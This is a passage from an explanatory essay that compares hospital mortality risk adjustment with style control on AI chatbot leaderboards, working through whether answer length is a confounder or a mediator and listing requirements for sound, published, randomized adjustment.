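The outcomes differ too. A death matters in itself, so the main dispute about hospital ratings is why some hospitals have more deaths than others. Leaderboard operators also have to ask whether votes measure what they want to know, because a vote is only a judge's opinion of an answer.

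### Before and after the provider acts

In 2011 the agency that runs Medicare paid for six statisticians, including Normand, to review its hospital ratings. Their report, *Statistical Issues in Assessing Hospital Performance* (Ash, Fienberg and colleagues, 2012), sorts the factors a rating might adjust for into three groups.

The first group is the patient's health before admission, and everyone agrees that a rating must adjust for it. The second is anything after admission that might result from care, such as an infection caught in the hospital or the length of the stay. Everyone also agrees that a rating should not adjust for these mediators. The third is features of the hospital itself, such as a special cardiac unit. Experts disagree about whether these may help stabilize the estimates for small hospitals, but Ash and colleagues keep them out of the calculation of expected deaths, since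 a hospital's rating should reflect any lives its cardiac unit saves.

The same condition can belong to either of the first two groups. Cardiogenic shock, for example, belongs to the first group if the patient arrived with it and to the second if it developed later.

On a leaderboard, the equivalent of hospital admission is when the model receives the prompt. The opponent, the side of the screen and the company behind the earlier conversation are already fixed by then. The model then produces the answer's length, headers and tone, so style control is more like adjusting for treatment than for case mix.

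Ash and colleagues mention a similar rule in employment discrimination cases, where courts typically require expert witnesses to leave out factors that the employer controls, such as job rank. Suppose a company pays all managers $100,000 and all clerks $50,000 but refuses to promote women. A regression that adjusts for rank would find no pay gap between men and women, because it compares only people of the same rank.

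LMSYS calls length a confounder, while Dubois and colleagues treat it as a mediator in their causal analysis. Length is a mediator if the question is how the choice of model affects votes, because the model determines the length, which may affect the vote. It can be a confounder if the question is how the quality of the content affects votes, since some models may write both better and longer answers. Answering the second question requires a measure of content that doesn't depend on the votes, and the Bradley–Terry regression has only the models' names to represent it.

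A stronger defense of style control is that, while a complication in the hospital makes a patient more likely to die, extra length may change a vote without making the answer any better. If so, correcting for length removes an error in measuring quality.

Hospitals can distort the measurement of their outcomes too. Normand and Shahian report that Florence Nightingale noticed hospitals discharging dying patients, whose deaths then occurred at other institutions. New York's 30-day rule solves this by changing how deaths are counted. Adjusting for length of stay instead might also have penalized hospitals whose patients went home early because they had recovered. Similarly, a leaderboard could show both answers in the same format, which would remove the effect of formatting without a regression. An operator can't do the same for length without changing what the answers say.

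### The same votes in two worlds

Suppose a model wins 65% of its battles against an opponent, which is a log-odds of 0.62. Its answers are two standard deviations longer than the opponent's, and the leaderboard's regression gives a length coefficient of 0.30. Length then accounts for 2 × 0.30 = 0.60 of the log-odds, leaving 0.02, so the adjusted win rate is about 50%.

In one world, the model pads its answers by repeating the question and restating its conclusion, and voters reward longer answers even when the extra text adds nothing. In the other world, voters don't care about length. The model adds a useful step, such as checking its calculation, and voters reward the better answer. Other models' longer answers also tend to contain such steps, so the regression gives the same length coefficient in both worlds.

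| | Padding | Useful step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recorded win rate | 65% | 65% |
| Adjusted win rate | About 50% | About 50% |
| Is the model's content better? | Barely | Yes |
| Win rate after adding as much filler to the opponent's answers | About 50% | 65% |

The correction is right in the first world, where the model had almost no real advantage, but wrong in the second, where it takes away credit for a useful check. The operator can't learn which world this is from more votes of the same kind, because the lengths and the chances of winning are identical in both. The operator could find out by running the experiment in the last row, which changes length without adding useful content.

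Real leaderboards are probably somewhere in between. If half of the 0.60 came from useful content, the right log-odds would be 0.32, or a win rate of 58%. The experiments with edited answers weakly suggest that length alone explains less than the regressions imply.

Zilinskas and colleagues encountered this problem in Compar:IA's data. The more a model formatted its answers, the more the correction lowered its rating, with a correlation of −0.98. This confirms that the correction works as designed, but it doesn't show whether the points it removed came from bias or from quality.

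### The case for comparing at equal length

The best reply is that some people want to know how models compare at equal length, perhaps because they pay by the word, read on a small screen, or plan to tell every model to be brief. In the second world, the model might have to drop its check to match the opponent's length, and it would then win about half of its battles. For these people, an adjusted win rate of 50% would therefore be correct in both worlds.

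This is a legitimate question as long as it is stated on the leaderboard. Dubois and colleagues do state it, and they list the assumption that people want this comparison among the method's limitations. The adjusted rate doesn't show which model gives better answers when both write as they normally do.

An operator also has to decide how to make the answers equal in length. Cutting the model's answers might remove the check, while padding the opponent's answers would leave it in place. The two methods give different results in the second world, and a length term in a regression doesn't distinguish between them. The estimate can also be poor for models that rarely write at the chosen length, as it was for Llama 3 70B's concise answers on AlpacaEval.

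Ash and colleagues similarly distinguish profiling a hospital from choosing one. An observed-to-expected ratio summarizes how a hospital did with its own patients, but a particular patient can't tell from it which hospital would be better.

Someone choosing a chatbot to use without changing its style will also get its usual length and formatting, so the raw score is more relevant if their tastes resemble the voters'. A company that will impose its own format will find a style-controlled score more useful. Neither score measures how often the model is correct.

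### Requirements for a sound adjustment

Hospital raters have published standards for this work. Krumholz, Brindis and Brush (2006), writing for the American Heart Association, list seven preferred attributes of a statistical model for public reporting:

- a clearly defined group of patients
- variables that make clinical sense
- accurate and timely data
- a reference time that separates the risk factors from the outcomes
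- a suitable outcome, measured over a standard period
- an analysis that allows for patients being grouped within hospitals
- disclosure of the methods and of how well the risk adjustment performs

Ash and colleagues endorse this list and add further requirements, including outside review, tests of the assumptions, reproducible analysis, regular re-evaluation and data rules that leave little room for gaming. Much of this applies to leaderboards, which also need requirements of their own.

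An operator should say in one sentence what each score estimates, because adjusting for another factor changes it. When Chen and colleagues added tone and emoji to style control, the estimate changed from who would win at equal length and formatting to who would win if tone and emoji use were equal too. Scale AI's correction for loading time estimates who would win if every answer took equally long to load, a strange question for models that improve their answers by thinking longer.

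**An operator should sort factors by when they arise.** The reference time that Krumholz and colleagues call for should be the moment the model receives the prompt. The operator can adjust every version of the ranking for factors settled before then. Corrections for features of the answer belong in a separate, labeled version. The HSMR's adjustment for palliative care went wrong partly because it had no such cutoff.

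Leaderboard operators should randomize what they can before turning to regression. They can randomly assign models to users, answers to sides of the screen, and formatting to answers. Hospital researchers had to look for substitutes for randomization, such as ambulance assignment.

**Sound adjustment requires testing whether effects are constant.** The link between recorded illness and death differed between the four West Midlands hospitals, and style can have different effects on different prompts. In the votes that Zilinskas and colleagues studied, an increase of one standard deviation in bold text was associated with 63.7% higher odds of winning on politics prompts and 15.0% higher odds on education prompts. The same increase in length was associated with 44.6% higher odds among shorter answers and 6.3% higher odds among longer ones. Lists were associated with 13.8% higher odds among the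 lowest-rated models and 5.4% lower odds among the highest-rated. If that difference is real, a single coefficient for lists would adjust the top models in the wrong direction. These estimates are exploratory, and some of the groups are small.

An operator can test for such differences by adding an interaction between the feature and the type of prompt, as Mohammed and colleagues did for hospitals and risk factors. Putter, Eikema and colleagues (2021) warn in *Benchmarking survival outcomes* that separate calculations for each group often miss real differences between hospitals when the groups are small, and that testing many groups produces more false alarms. A reasonable compromise is to fit separate coefficients only for large categories where the effects clearly differ.

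Sound adjustment limits the rated party's control over the variables it adjusts for. Massachusetts had senior surgeons check the entries that most affected expected deaths. Such audits are less useful for answer length, since the leaderboard operator already counts it accurately. The risk there is that a developer writes answers with the correction in mind, as in the truncation attack on AlpacaEval.

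Hospital statistics offer a partial remedy. Ash and colleagues recommend checking how much the risk adjustment changes when one hospital is left out, because a large or unusual hospital can distort it. A leaderboard could similarly estimate the style coefficients for each company's models from battles that don't involve that company. This matters most for companies whose models appear in many battles, such as Google and OpenAI. An operator should also track features that aren't in the regression, as Lamparth and colleagues recommend.

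Hospitals and AI companies can help improve the adjustments used to rate them. Putter and colleagues treat their adjustment as ongoing work that takes account of hospitals' feedback, because benchmarking works only if hospitals trust it. AI companies could likewise point out errors in a leaderboard, but each would benefit from corrections that favor its own style, so the leaderboard's operator should publish the companies' proposals and explain why it accepted the ones it did.

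**Leaderboards should publish raw and adjusted scores with their uncertainty.** In the example above, the raw win rate of 65% is right if the apparent effect of length comes entirely from useful content, and the adjusted rate of 50% is right if it comes entirely from padding. If it comes partly from each, the right win rate is somewhere in between. But if voters dislike padding, the model's content could deserve a win rate above 65%.

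Readers tend to remember the score and forget the interval, so Ash and colleagues suggest publishing the probability that a hospital's true ratio is above some limit. They criticize the original rule for readmission penalties because it treated 11 readmissions against 10 expected the same as 110 against 100. An average hospital would do at least that badly by chance about 40% of the time in the first case, but less than 20% of the time in the second. On a leaderboard, if one model leads another by 10 points and the lead has a standard error of 10, the probability that the leader is really stronger is about 84%, which is more informative than the two models' ranks.

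**Sound adjustment requires checking the result against something other than votes.** Normand and Shahian found few published studies that compared adjusted death rates with experts' assessments of care. In one, inspectors who visited Veterans Affairs hospitals found differences in surgical care that matched the adjusted rates. Such checks matter because even a well-designed adjustment can leave a weak measure, as Girling and colleagues showed for English death ratios.

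A leaderboard could have experts check the facts in battles where the raw and adjusted rankings favor different models. Zilinskas and colleagues counted 7,273 such battles in their data. The experts' verdicts would be better evidence than another comparison with benchmarks, because they would cover the cases where the rankings disagree. The experts would need enough time and clear criteria, or they too might favor longer answers.

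### What current leaderboards do

| Requirement | Where leaderboards meet it | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State the question | AlpacaEval asks about equal length | Arena and Compar:IA say what they remove, but less clearly what the result estimates |
| Sort factors by timing | Arena has separate terms for the side of the screen and the earlier company | Style control treats the model's own choices like outside factors |
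| Randomize | Arena and Agent Arena assign models at random | Neither Arena nor Compar:IA has reported a randomized formatting trial |
| Test for constant effects | Arena suspended style control for search | Arena's overall text ranking still pools very different tasks |
| Limit the rated party's control | AlpacaEval penalizes large length coefficients, and Arena shares coefficients across models | Neither reports how features outside the correction change in response to it |
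| Publish both scores with uncertainty | Arena publishes both for text, with confidence intervals | Agent Arena has no style-controlled version |
| Check outside the votes | Researchers compared Compar:IA with seven benchmarks | The comparison did not show which ranking is better |

Leaderboards do best on disclosure. LMArena introduced its current way of showing uncertainty in ranks in November 2025, and Arena released Arena-Rank, the software behind its leaderboard, in February 2026.

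A randomized trial of formatting would fill the most important gap, and it need not be large. The site would show one randomly chosen answer in each battle as plain text and leave the other as it is. If formatting raised an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 53%, about 2,200 votes would give an 80% chance of detecting the effect. That is less than 2% of the number in the Compar:IA study.
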